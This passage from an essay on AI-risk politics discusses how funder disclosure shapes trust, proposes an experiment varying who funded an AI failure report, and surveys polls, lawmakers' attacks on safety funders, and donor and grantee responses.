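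That result suggests that disclosing funding makes readers more careful, which is sensible if funders sometimes distort results, but also leads them to discount good work for a reason unrelated to its quality. Readers of AI news may react more strongly than the physicians did, since many learn the funder's name from a hostile post instead of a neutral line below an article. They may also react less strongly, because few people have heard of Coefficient Giving, while doctors know why a drug company might want a favorable result.

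An experimenter could separate these possibilities by giving people the same report of an AI failure but varying who is said to have funded it. One group might read that a foundation with Anthropic shares paid for the report, another that OpenAI did, and a third that the government did, while a fourth would see no funder. The experimenter could then ask how much people trust the report, how concerned they are about AI, and how strongly they support safety research. Their answers would show whether suspicion of a donor also makes people doubt the danger or the research. A fifth group could read the accusation together with the donor's reply.

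Opinion polls give only rough hints of the attacks' effect. Unprompted concern kept rising in the Existential Risk Observatory's surveys after Sacks's accusation, though the accusation could have slowed the rise. Attacks like his might help explain why concern grew among liberals but not conservatives in YouGov's polls, since conservatives were more likely to hear them from politicians they trusted. But conservatives also heard Trump dismiss the danger itself, and the polls can't separate the effects of the two messages.

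### Lawmakers, donors and grantees

The accusations gave officials a public argument against regulation, but they did not determine the administration's policy. Platformer reported in May 2026 that Trump was quietly reviving government review of powerful models before release, a Biden-era idea that his own officials had mocked. People were still using Sacks's phrase "doomer industrial complex" at the time. Bass has asked Congress to investigate METR's funding. The Bull Moose Project wants scrutiny of fellowships and of groups that pass money on, and it also wants a federal law to override state rules.

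Some politicians associated themselves with the warnings despite the attacks. The Stanford Review counted 27 members of Congress who reposted Coxon's thread. Ben Cumming of the Future of Life Institute told The Philadelphia Inquirer that AI was the only issue on which Steve Bannon, Ralph Nader, Glenn Beck and Bernie Sanders were fighting for the same thing. Labour unions and a conservative think tank had signed a declaration with the institute's support, though they didn't necessarily fear extinction. Guardrails Alliance had more trouble with its natural allies. Some Democrats objected that by opposing members of their party, the group might help elect Republicans who were less inclined to regulate AI.

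News about one side's fundraising seems to have led at least one donor to fund the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund and takes part in New York's effective altruism community, told Curi that he began giving to candidates after he saw Leading the Future's early fundraising. He feared that politicians would keep quiet about AI if a rich opponent might punish them. He has since given to both parties.

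The clearest documented effect on grantees is a reluctance to criticize openly, which predates the accusations of 2025. The researcher who spoke of an "epic infiltration" asked for anonymity to avoid trouble with funders linked to effective altruism. One anonymous source isn't enough to establish how common that fear is, and the funders may never have punished anyone. But a scientist who depends on a few donors has reason to be careful even without a threat. More funders with different views would make criticism safer and weaken the charge that a single network pays for the fear of AI.
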